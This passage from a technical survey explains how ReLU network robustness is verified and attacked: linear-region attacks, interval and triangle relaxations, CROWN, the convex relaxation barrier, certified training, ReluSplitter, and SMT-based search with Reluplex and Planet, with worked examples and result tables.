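At x₀ = 1 in the example network, the second ReLU receives exactly 0, so x₀ satisfies both of the ReLU's cases. The rule above keeps the inactive case, whose linear program has no solution, while the active case gives the correct distance, 1. We can handle such a tie by solving both programs and taking the smaller result. With k ties this could take 2ᵏ programs, but Croce and Hein point out that inputs on a boundary have measure zero, so they can be ignored in practice.

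Inputs near a boundary are a bigger problem because a small change in the reference input x₀ can decide whether the method finds a solution. At x₀ = 0.99, the program has none, although label B's score matches the original label's at a distance of 1.01. At x₀ = 1.01, the program returns the exact distance, 0.99.

The region's size is not set in advance and can be unbounded, as it is for the example network at x₀ = 1.5, so describing it as a small neighbourhood is not quite right. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) shows pairs of traffic-sign images that look quite different but lie in the same linear region, and concludes that some regions cover large parts of the input space. We can't infer the size of a typical region from a few pairs. The results on digits and photographs are better evidence that the regions are often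 large enough to be useful, since every adversarial example found there came from the linear region of the original image. For images where none was found, we can't tell whether the network was robust or the region was too small.

### What later attacks and verifiers did with the idea

One reviewer suggested choosing between the cases at random instead of always following x₀. Choosing randomly for each ReLU separately would often give a pattern that no input has, like the fourth pattern of the example network. Croce and Hein avoid this by choosing a random input and using its activation pattern. They then solve the same kind of problem in that input's region, still minimising the distance to x₀. For L-infinity distance this is a linear program. For L2 distance, which they use in their experiments, it is a convex quadratic program, with a quadratic function to minimise but linear constraints.

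Their attack starts with the region of x₀, which sometimes already contains the nearest adversarial example. It then alternates between sampling random points around several good candidates and sampling close to the best one so far. The solution usually lies where several boundaries meet, and the number of regions touching such a point grows roughly exponentially with the number of boundaries, so simply moving to the neighbouring region does not work. With their settings, the attack examines at most 1,531 regions per image.

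Croce and Hein compared the results with exact optima for 50 digits on each of two small networks. The table gives the size of each attack's perturbation divided by the size of the smallest possible one, so 1 is optimal. DeepFool is a fast attack that they also used as a starting point, and Carlini–Wagner was the strongest known attack at the time.

| Attack | 50 ReLUs: average | 50 ReLUs: worst | 65 ReLUs: average | 65 ReLUs: worst |
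|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| DeepFool | 1.12 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.60 |
| L-BFGS | 1.27 | 2.29 | 1.02 | 1.35 |

On larger networks, their attack beat Carlini–Wagner in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%. The exact method did not scale to these networks, so nobody could compare the results with the exact optimum. On the small networks, the exact method was needed to prove the attack's solutions optimal, because the attack had searched only a few of the regions.

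*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) uses the linear model at x₀ to look for inputs that violate a robustness certificate because of rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. The linear model matches the network exactly near x₀, so solving for an adversarial example against it gives a promising direction for attacking the real network.

Exact verifiers keep both cases of each ReLU, including the one that Bastani and colleagues delete. MIPVerify, one of the tools in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, does this while minimising the same distance, so it can return the exact value of ρ. Sherlock, which computes the range of a network's output, solves the restricted linear program to find the best value within one linear region, then uses integer programming to look for a better value elsewhere.

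In a 2018 talk, Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that exact measurement of robustness had not scaled for them, and presented ongoing work that replaced the network with a decision tree. Each leaf is a single conjunction of linear constraints, so the check needs one linear program per leaf rather than 2ⁿ in total. For a tree with 4,354 leaves that controlled a moving paddle, checking robustness at one point took 52.8 seconds.

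## Removing disjunctions with bounds and convex relaxations

A convex relaxation keeps all the original solutions and adds others, so its linear program covers every run of the network and can prove robustness. Before relaxing anything, a verifier uses bounds on the values inside the network to find disjunctions it can remove without changing the set of solutions.

### Interval bounds

Albarghouthi describes this approach as running the network on an infinite set of inputs instead of a single one. The simplest version keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every value and updates them layer by layer. For a linear unit, the smallest possible output combines the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights. For the largest possible output, the lower and upper bounds are swapped. A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into one from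 max(0, l) to max(0, u). This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

For the example network with ε = 5/4, this gives

−1/4 ≤ z₁ ≤ 9/4 and −9/4 ≤ z₂ ≤ 1/4,
0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 9/4 and 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 1/4.

The margin is 1 + 2·h₁ − 7·h₂, so it is at least 1 + 0 − 7/4 = −3/4. The true minimum is 1. The bound is too low because interval bounds don't account for both ReLUs depending on the same input, so the calculation combines h₁ = 0, which requires x ≤ −1, with h₂ = 1/4, which requires x = 5/4.

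The toy network in Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, has the same problem. Its two inputs range from −2 to 2, and it computes

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), y = −a − b.

The task is to prove y > −5. Both a and b can reach 4, so interval bounds only give y ≥ −8. But a and b are never both positive, and the true minimum is −4.

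### Stable neurons

If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active on all allowed inputs, and we can replace its disjunction with h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive, and we can replace the disjunction with h = 0. In both cases, the neuron is called stable. A ReLU whose input can be both positive and negative is unstable and keeps its disjunction.

In the example network with ε = 0.9, the bounds are 0.1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1.9 and −1.9 ≤ z₂ ≤ −0.1. Both neurons are stable, so fixing one activation pattern was enough for this box. With ε = 5/4, both neurons are unstable.

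Every stable neuron halves the number of activation patterns a verifier may have to consider. If bounds show that 250 of 300 ReLUs are stable, at most 2⁵⁰ patterns remain instead of 2³⁰⁰.

Loose bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose we add a ReLU with input y + 5 to the toy network. Interval bounds only show that the input lies between −3 and 5, but it never falls below 1, so the ReLU is always active.

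### The triangle relaxation

For unstable neurons, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaces the disjunction with three linear inequalities:

h ≥ 0 ∧ h ≥ z ∧ h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality puts h on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together, the three inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Its area is −l·u/2, so tighter bounds make the relaxation more accurate.

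Max pooling has a similar relaxation. The output h is at least every value zₖ in the patch, and at most the largest of the lower bounds lₖ plus the sum of all the differences zₖ − lₖ. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that Ehlers's relaxation of max pooling is not the tightest possible, whereas the triangle is the tightest for a single ReLU.

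We minimise the margin subject to the input box, the linear layers and the triangles. Every run of the network on an allowed input satisfies these constraints, so the LP's minimum is at most the true minimum. If the LP's minimum is positive, every such input has a positive margin, which proves robustness against that rival label.

A negative minimum does not settle whether the network is robust, because the LP's solution may contain values that the network never computes. We can run the network on the x from that solution, and if it gives the wrong label, we have a counterexample. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and a complete verifier splits the problem into cases.

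For the example network with ε = 5/4, the upper edge of the second triangle is h₂ ≤ (x + 5/4)/10. The margin is lowest when h₂ is on this edge and h₁ is as small as possible, which gives

1 + 2·max(0, x + 1) − 0.7·(x + 5/4).

This falls until x = −1 and rises afterwards. Its minimum is 0.825, so the network is robust for ε = 5/4, which intervals could not prove.

With ε = 7/4, the upper edge becomes h₂ ≤ 3·(x + 7/4)/14. The minimum is again at x = −1, where the LP solution has h₂ = 9/56 and a margin of 1 − 9/8 = −1/8. But in the real network, z₂ = −2 at that input, so h₂ = 0 and the margin is 1. The second triangle's area has grown from 9/32 to 33/32, and the relaxation is now too loose to prove robustness.

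| | Minimum margin, ε = 5/4 | Minimum margin, ε = 7/4 | Proves robustness for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −3/4 | −17/4 | ε < 1.14 |
| Triangle LP | 0.825 | −1/8 | ε < 1.69 |
| True value | 1 | 1 | ε < 2 |

In the toy network of Bunel and colleagues, the triangles are enough for an exact answer. Their upper edges give a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − x₁ − x₂)/2, and adding these inequalities gives a + b ≤ 4. So y is at least −4, and the additional ReLU that receives y + 5 is stable.

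Linear programs (LPs) can also improve the bounds on hidden neurons. Ehlers starts with intervals and tightens them by repeatedly solving LPs. Each neuron takes two LPs, one for the lower bound l and one for the upper bound u, and the better bounds shrink the triangles in later layers. Salman and colleagues note that practical networks can have millions of neurons, which means this takes a lot of computation.

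### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation avoids an LP solver. For each unstable ReLU, it keeps the upper edge of the triangle but replaces the two lower edges with a single line:

α·z ≤ h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

Any such α is valid, because α·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

The method starts with the margin and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU output with its lower line if the output's coefficient is positive, or its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the formulas for the previous linear layer to get an expression in that layer's inputs, and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs are left. A linear expression is easy to minimize over a box, since the minimum occurs with each input at one end of its range.

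In the example with ε = 5/4, h₁ has coefficient 2 and h₂ has coefficient −7. The substitution gives

margin ≥ 1 + 2α·(x + 1) − 0.7·(x + 5/4) = 0.125 + 2α + (2α − 0.7)·x.

The smallest value of the right side over the box depends on α:

| Slope α of the first ReLU's lower line | ε = 5/4 | ε = 7/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | −4.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Same slope as the upper line | 0.55 | −0.18 |
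| Best slope (0.35 and 0.75, respectively) | 0.825 | −0.125 |

CROWN, a widely used method from 2018, sets α = 1 if u is larger than −l and α = 0 otherwise. Here it sets α = 1 both times, which gives a proof at ε = 5/4. DeepPoly uses the same relaxation under another name, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. The older methods Fast-Lin and DeepZ use parallel lines. Salman and colleagues report that CROWN and DeepPoly can give better results than these older methods, although parallel lines do slightly better in this example.

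The best slopes give exactly the minima of the triangle LP. This follows from LP duality. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual problem whose solutions give lower bounds on the minimum, and the best of these bounds equals the minimum. Salman and colleagues show that propagation constructs a dual solution greedily, layer by layer.

α-CROWN, the optimised form, improves the slopes by gradient ascent. A verifier can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. The competition winner α,β-CROWN runs this on graphics processors and, according to Ladner and colleagues, optimises the bounds on hidden layers together with the final bound.

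### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, researchers had proposed many relaxations of this kind, some in the original variables and some in the dual. Salman and colleagues put them into a common framework and proved that none can give a better bound than the LP with the tightest relaxation of each nonlinear unit. For ReLU networks, this is the triangle LP.

To find out how much a perfect solution would help, they solved this LP for every neuron and then for the margin, a method they call LP-ALL. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared the results with those of a fast greedy method by Wong and Kolter, PGD attacks, and an exact integer-programming method that had an hour per problem.

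They measured robust error, the share of test images that the network mislabels after some change of at most ε. Failed proofs count as errors in the upper bounds. The following results are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

| Training | ε | Ordinary error (%) | Robust error, exact method (%) | Upper bound, LP-ALL (%) | Upper bound, greedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05 | 10.16–13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
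| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On PGD examples | 0.1 | 3.33 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| On greedy bounds | 0.1 | 4.09 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

The exact method gives a range when it runs out of time on some images. In the first row, at least 12.9% of the images are robust but LP-ALL cannot prove it. For the network trained on PGD examples, the figure is at least 27.2%. LP-ALL always does better than the greedy method, but most of the gap to the exact method remains.

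Salman and colleagues also estimated the pointwise robustness ρ for ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST networks with normal or PGD training, the distance to the nearest adversarial example PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the largest distance certified by an LP. The ratio was below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained on greedy bounds, and between 1.5 and 2 on CIFAR-10. The true ρ lies between the two distances, so weak attacks may account for part of the gap.

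"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" concluded that faster or better ways of solving the same relaxation would not lead to tight verification. The evidence is strong for networks not trained for verification. The conclusion does not apply to verifiers that split ReLUs into cases, or to relaxations that use more information than one ReLU's input and output.

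### Relaxing several neurons together

The example network shows what the triangles leave out. With ε = 7/4, the LP makes h₂ positive while h₁ is 0, which is impossible because the first ReLU switches on before the second. Every allowed input satisfies the inequality

h₂ ≤ (3/11)·h₁.

Both sides are 0 for x ≤ −1, and they are equal at x = 7/4, where h₁ = 11/4 and h₂ = 3/4. Between these points, h₂ stays below the limit. The margin is therefore at least 1 + 2·h₁ − (21/11)·h₁ = 1 + h₁/11 ≥ 1. Adding this one inequality between the two neurons raises the lower bound from −1/8, which was inconclusive, to the exact minimum of 1.

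A multi-neuron relaxation uses inequalities of this kind. In principle, it could describe the smallest convex set containing all joint values of a layer's neurons, but this can take a huge number of inequalities, so practical methods work with small groups of neurons.

Looking at a neuron's inputs separately is sometimes enough to get an exact bound. The maximum of two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 is x₂ + h, where h = ReLU(z) and z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives h ≤ (z + 1)/2, which only proves that the maximum is at most 1.5. But h ≤ 1 − x₂ also holds, and adding x₂ to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. The triangle relaxation can't include this inequality because it bounds h using only z.

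*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes single neurons in this way and reports that its fast propagation algorithm outperforms the strongest possible algorithm limited by the 2019 barrier. Mao, Zhang and Vechev classify a closely related relaxation as multi-neuron in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), so the boundary between single-neuron and multi-neuron relaxations depends on the definition.

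### What relaxations can express

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different bounds. Baader and colleagues therefore ask whether a function has at least one ReLU network for which a relaxation gives exact bounds on every input box. For continuous piecewise-linear functions of one input, their answers are:

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
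|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| CROWN/DeepPoly with fixed slope | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

With two or more inputs, the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds on every box, even for some functions that are both monotone and convex. For example, no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs has exact triangle bounds on every box. This is surprising, because evaluating a monotone function at the lowest and highest corners of a box is enough to find its exact range there.

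Mao and colleagues prove that multi-neuron relaxations have limits too, even if they compute the best possible convex set for each layer. Their example starts with two inputs between −1 and 1 and computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5·x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5·x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first part can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint (1, 1). Any convex relaxation of the first part must include the midpoint, where the final output is 0, although the true minimum is 1.

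Mao and colleagues show that relaxing several layers together also fails for some networks unless the relaxation covers all layers at once. They insert layers that pass values on unchanged, until no group of layers relaxed together spans both parts of the example. Multiplying the output by a large constant then makes the error as large as desired. They call this result a universal convex barrier.

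NP-completeness already made an exact polynomial-time relaxation unlikely. The new result does not depend on whether P equals NP, and it applies even to relaxations that take exponential time to compute.

Unlike the triangle relaxation, the best layer-by-layer relaxation can give exact bounds for every continuous piecewise-linear function if we choose the right network to represent it. However, the proof adds a component that clips the network's output to its exact range, so we must already know that range to build the network. For the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1, an ordinary network that takes maxima in pairs gives exact bounds.

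Splitting the input set into suitable pieces also restores exactness. In the worst case, the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron one, and sometimes it needs exponentially fewer. But the layer-by-layer relaxation requires more computation per piece, so we can't infer from the worst-case count which method is faster on a trained network.

Mao and colleagues write that all existing verifiers that split the problem into pieces use single-neuron relaxations for those pieces. They overlook BICCOS, which *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces as part of α,β-CROWN. When BICCOS proves the property for one combination of ReLU cases, it adds constraints that exclude that combination elsewhere in the search. It can generate hundreds of useful constraints this way, including on networks too large for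 earlier methods of this type.

*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) presents an incomplete verifier that tightens bounds by treating each hidden layer in turn as the last layer. The verifier proved more properties than PRIMA, which relates several neurons at once, and took 44.6% less time, so relating more neurons is not the only way to get better bounds.

### Training networks to be easier to verify

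Developers can also change the network. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) add a term to the training objective that rewards stable neurons. For a neuron with bounds l and u, the term is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is negative when the bounds have opposite signs and positive when they have the same sign. Lowering this term therefore pushes the neuron towards being always active or always inactive. The bounds depend on ε, so a neuron that is stable for the ε used in training may be unstable for a larger one. Salman and colleagues note that the method speeds up exact verification but somewhat reduces performance.

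Certified training uses a verifier's bound as the training objective. For the network trained this way in the last row of the robust-error table, the greedy bound proves robustness for about 82% of the test images at ε = 0.1, and the exact method finishes within its time limit. With normal training, the same network design has a greedy bound of 99.39% robust error at ε = 0.05, so the bound proves robustness for almost no images.

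Certified training lowers accuracy, especially when it covers large input changes. Ordinary error rises from 4.09% for training with ε = 0.1 to 39.22% with ε = 0.3. Verification still times out on some networks trained this way.

Simple intervals work surprisingly well in training. Baader and colleagues wrote in 2023 that all the best certified training methods were based on intervals, although tighter relaxations give better bounds on a finished network. They cite earlier work showing that tighter relaxations make the training objective harder to optimise. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations, but have not tested this.

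### Making stable neurons unstable

Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, do the opposite. Their 2025 tool ReluSplitter replaces stable neurons with unstable ones without changing the network's function. For a neuron with input z between l and u, it picks a number τ strictly between these bounds. In the simplest version, it then computes

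a = ReLU(z − τ), b = ReLU(τ − z), h = ReLU(a − b + τ).

The difference a − b is always z − τ, so h = ReLU(z), as before. But the inputs of a and b can each be positive or negative, so both neurons are unstable.

In Li and Nguyen's example, z = x₁ + x₂ + 1 lies between 3 and 7, and they choose τ = 4.5. The input of a then ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, and the input of b from −2.5 to 1.5. The original network had two unstable neurons out of three, and the new one has four unstable neurons, which raises the maximum number of case combinations from 4 to 16.

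The relaxation also becomes looser. At z = 4.5, the true values are a = b = 0 and h = 4.5. Their triangle relaxations allow a and b each to be as large as 0.9375, so the LP allows any h between about 3.56 and 5.44.

On a benchmark of fully connected MNIST networks, ReluSplitter made verification more than five times slower on average. On convolutional and residual networks, it turned some problems that verifiers had solved in under 120 seconds into ones they could not solve in 1,200. The new problem has the same correct answer as the original, so a verifier that gives conflicting answers to the two has made an error on one of them. The 2026 competition included a benchmark made with the tool.

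## Searching the cases with satisfiability solvers

A relaxation can leave a query undecided, and solving a linear program for each of 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns is infeasible. SAT and SMT solvers also search through the cases, but when a combination of cases fails, they record which choices made it fail. A record of only a few choices can exclude a huge number of patterns at once.

### DPLL(T)

Most SMT solvers follow the DPLL(T) design. DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, is an algorithm from the early 1960s for Boolean formulas. The T stands for a theory, here linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

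The solver introduces a Boolean variable for each disjunction. In the example network, a₁ stands for "the first ReLU is active" and a₂ for "the second ReLU is active". If a₁ is true, the constraints z₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ = z₁ apply. If it is false, z₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0 apply. A SAT engine chooses the truth values, and a theory solver tests whether the resulting conjunction of linear constraints has a solution. They repeat four steps:

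1. The engine looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false. The remaining literal must be true, so the engine sets it. This step is called unit propagation.
2. The theory solver tests the linear constraints for all the values set so far.
3. If the constraints have a solution, the engine guesses a value for some variable that has none. If every variable already has a value, the solution is a counterexample and the search ends.
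4. If the constraints have no solution, the theory solver returns a set of choices that cannot hold together. The engine adds a clause that forbids this set, undoes some of its guesses and returns to step 1.

Adding these clauses is known as clause learning. The formula is unsatisfiable once a contradiction appears that does not depend on any guess.

In the example network with ε = 7/4, the box, the linear layers and the label constraint 7·h₂ ≥ 1 + 2·h₁ always apply. We also add h₁ ≥ 0, which is true in both cases of the first ReLU.

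| Values | Origin of the newest value | Linear constraints | Learned clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ true | guess | solvable, for example by x = 7/4, h₁ = 0 | – |
| a₂ true, a₁ false | guess | x ≥ 1 contradicts x ≤ −1 | a₁ ∨ ¬a₂ |
| a₂ true, a₁ true | first learned clause | x ≥ 2 contradicts x ≤ 7/4 | ¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂ |
| a₂ false | both learned clauses | h₁ ≤ −1/2 contradicts h₁ ≥ 0 | a₂ |

The first two learned clauses imply ¬a₂, because if a₂ were true, they would require a₁ to be both true and false. The last row then shows that a₂ cannot be false either. The solver has no guesses left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the network is robust for ε = 7/4. With ε = 3, the search would stop in the third row, because every x from 2 to 3 is a counterexample.

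The last clause doesn't contain a₁, although a₁ had no value at that point. Without the constraint h₁ ≥ 0, the theory solver would have accepted h₁ = −1/2, and the engine would have had to try both values of a₁.

The theory solver finds the responsible choices from its proof of infeasibility, a weighted sum of the constraints that gives a contradiction. Constraints with weight zero don't contribute to the contradiction, so the learned clause can leave out choices that added only such constraints.

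A clause that involves k of a network's n ReLUs excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ patterns. In a network with 300 ReLUs, a clause with two literals removes a quarter of all patterns, while one with 300 literals removes only one. Clause learning is therefore worthwhile only if the conflicts involve few ReLUs.

### Tracing a conflict back to its cause

Many values come from propagation rather than from guesses, so the engine has to trace a conflict back through the clauses that produced them. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with an example that amounts to four clauses:

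(¬v₁ ∨ v₂) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ v₃ ∨ v₅) ∧ (¬v₂ ∨ v₄) ∧ (¬v₃ ∨ ¬v₄).

Suppose the engine sets v₅ to false in its third guess and v₁ to true in its sixth. Propagation then sets v₂, v₄ and v₃ to true, which violates the last clause. To find the cause, the engine replaces each propagated value with the values that forced it. Here v₁ forced v₂, which forced v₄, while v₁ and ¬v₅ together forced v₃. This leaves v₁ and ¬v₅, so the engine learns the clause ¬v₁ ∨ v₅.

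The fourth and fifth guesses did not contribute to the conflict, so the engine can return directly to the state after the third guess, where the new clause immediately sets v₁ to false. The original DPLL algorithm would keep the fourth and fifth guesses and could hit the same conflict again after changing either of them.

### The first attempts

Pulina and Tacchella applied SMT solvers to neural networks in 2010. Their networks used sigmoids. They replaced these with piecewise-linear approximations and passed the resulting formula to an existing solver. If the solver returned a counterexample that the real network handled correctly, they refined the approximation and tried again. They published a second study, "Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks", in 2012. According to Katz and colleagues, the approach worked only for networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

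General solvers stall so early partly because the Boolean part of a network formula contains almost no information. Duong and colleagues start with one clause per ReLU, v ∨ ¬v, which is true whatever the value of v. Unit propagation therefore can't infer anything until the theory solver finds conflicts, which may require solving many linear programs.

Conflicts also appear late. The theory solver receives only the constraints for the chosen cases, so it cannot enforce the remaining ReLUs. In the first row of the trace, it accepted h₁ = 0 at x = 7/4, although the network computes h₁ = 11/4 there. In a large network, it may accept hundreds of such impossible values, so the engine makes many guesses before reaching a conflict, and the resulting clauses can be long.

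General SMT solvers also calculate with exact fractions. Katz and colleagues estimate that this is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic.

### Reluplex

Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) postpones guessing whether each ReLU is active or inactive for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method with rules for ReLUs and represents each one by an input variable b and an output variable f.

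Simplex stores a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds, and the algorithm repairs one violation at a time. The equations express some variables, called basic, in terms of the others. An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. To change a basic variable, simplex first performs a pivot, which solves that variable's equation for a non-basic variable so that the two swap roles. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no variable in its equation can move in the direction needed, the constraints have no solution.

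Reluplex also lets the current values temporarily violate f = max(0, b). It first repairs all violated bounds. Then it picks a pair that violates the ReLU relation and either sets f to max(0, b) or sets b to f, after a pivot if necessary. This can push other variables out of bounds, and simplex then repairs those bounds. If all the bounds and ReLU relations hold, the current values are a solution.

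These repairs could go on forever, so after five repairs of the same ReLU, Reluplex splits the problem into one part with b ≥ 0 and another with b ≤ 0. This limit guarantees that the search ends, and many ReLUs never need a split.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network with one input x and two ReLUs:

b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂.

The query asks whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. All values start at 0.

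| Repair | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y = f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ = max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ = x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ = −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

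Reluplex writes each equation with an extra variable that must equal 0, and a "violated equation" in the table is one whose extra variable is out of bounds. The method finds the solution x = 0.5 without splitting. Katz and colleagues write that this network always returns its input, but their equations give the absolute value of x. The two are the same for inputs between 0 and 1, so the example still works.

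### Tighter bounds and fewer splits

During the search, Reluplex derives new bounds from the equations. Suppose it splits on the second ReLU of our example network and tries the active case, z₂ ≥ 0. Since x = z₂ + 1, the input x is at least 1, and z₁ = x + 1 is at least 2. The first ReLU must therefore be active, so Reluplex does not need to split on it.

Katz and colleagues tighten the bounds of one variable after every pivot, and use all the equations to tighten bounds once every few thousand pivots. This takes time, but they often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the new bounds made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

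When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current case has no solution, and Reluplex checks which split caused the contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it undoes the last three at once, along with the choice made in the fifth.

The implementation uses floating-point numbers for speed. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶, but this does not guarantee correct verdicts.

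### Reluplex against general solvers

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. They used two ACAS Xu networks and eight simple queries, each a test of whether some output could reach a given value. The time limit was four hours.

| Solver | Queries solved (of 8) | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
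| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi was fast when it could solve a query without splitting, but it timed out whenever it had to split.

All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison covers finding solutions but not proving that none exist. The Gurobi encoding also used one very large constant for every ReLU instead of bounds computed from the network. This makes the relaxation looser than necessary, so integer programming can probably do better than these results. The gap to the SMT solvers is more convincing, since two of them solved none of the queries in four hours.

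### The results on ACAS Xu

The main experiment used all 45 ACAS Xu networks, which together need less than 3 MB and were designed to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one. In the table, times are averages per answered query, and the last column gives the maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks.

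| Property | Result | Time | Nested splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | proven for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 2.7 hours | 47 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proven for 1 network | 8 minutes | 55 |
| | false for 35 networks | 39 minutes | 44 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | proven for 42 networks | 11 minutes | 22 |
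| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | proven for 42 networks | 5 minutes | 21 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | proven for 1 network | 5.4 hours | 46 |
| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | proven for 2 networks, with different input ranges | 50 and 5.5 hours | 50 and 49 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timeout for 1 network | – | – |
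| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | false for 1 network | 11 hours | 69 |
| Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | proven for 1 network | 28 hours | 48 |

Reluplex answered 166 of the 171 queries. The nested splits covered between 7% and 23% of the 300 ReLUs. For the first property, the search made about 37,000 splits per proven network, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible activation patterns.

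The 35 violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable. These networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The violation after "weak left" was a real error, where the network's output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

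Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness at five arbitrary inputs of one network. At the first input, Reluplex found an adversarial example for ε = 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved that none exists for ε = 0.025 in about ten minutes, so the pointwise robustness ρ is between these values. Larger boxes, which usually leave more ReLUs unstable, took much longer. At the fifth input, the proof took 6 seconds for ε = 0.01, 22 minutes for ε = 0.05 and four hours for ε = 0.1.

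These networks had 300 ReLUs, while earlier work could handle only 20 hidden units. But they had only five inputs, and some proofs still took more than a day. Proving global robustness requires two copies of the network, and Katz and colleagues could do it only for small networks.

### Planet and Marabou

Ehlers's tool Planet, also from 2017, searches over the ReLU cases with a SAT engine but gives the theory solver more information. For every ReLU whose case has not been chosen, it adds the triangle relaxation to the linear program.

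In the example network with ε = 7/4, this means the search needs only one guess. If a₂ is true, the triangle's constraint h₁ ≥ z₁ forces x ≥ 2, which is outside the box, so the engine learns ¬a₂ without trying either value of a₁. If a₂ is false, h₁ ≥ 0 gives the same contradiction as before. The search needs two conflicts instead of three, and both clauses contain a single literal.

Bunel and colleagues treat Planet and Reluplex as special cases of branch and bound, a search scheme from optimisation. Duong and colleagues criticise both tools for moving the choice between cases from the Boolean formula to the theory solver, which triggers a split only when it needs one. They say this loses most of the benefit of clause learning. The criticism fits Reluplex better than Planet, because Planet, as Ehlers describes it, derives conflict clauses from its failed linear programs.

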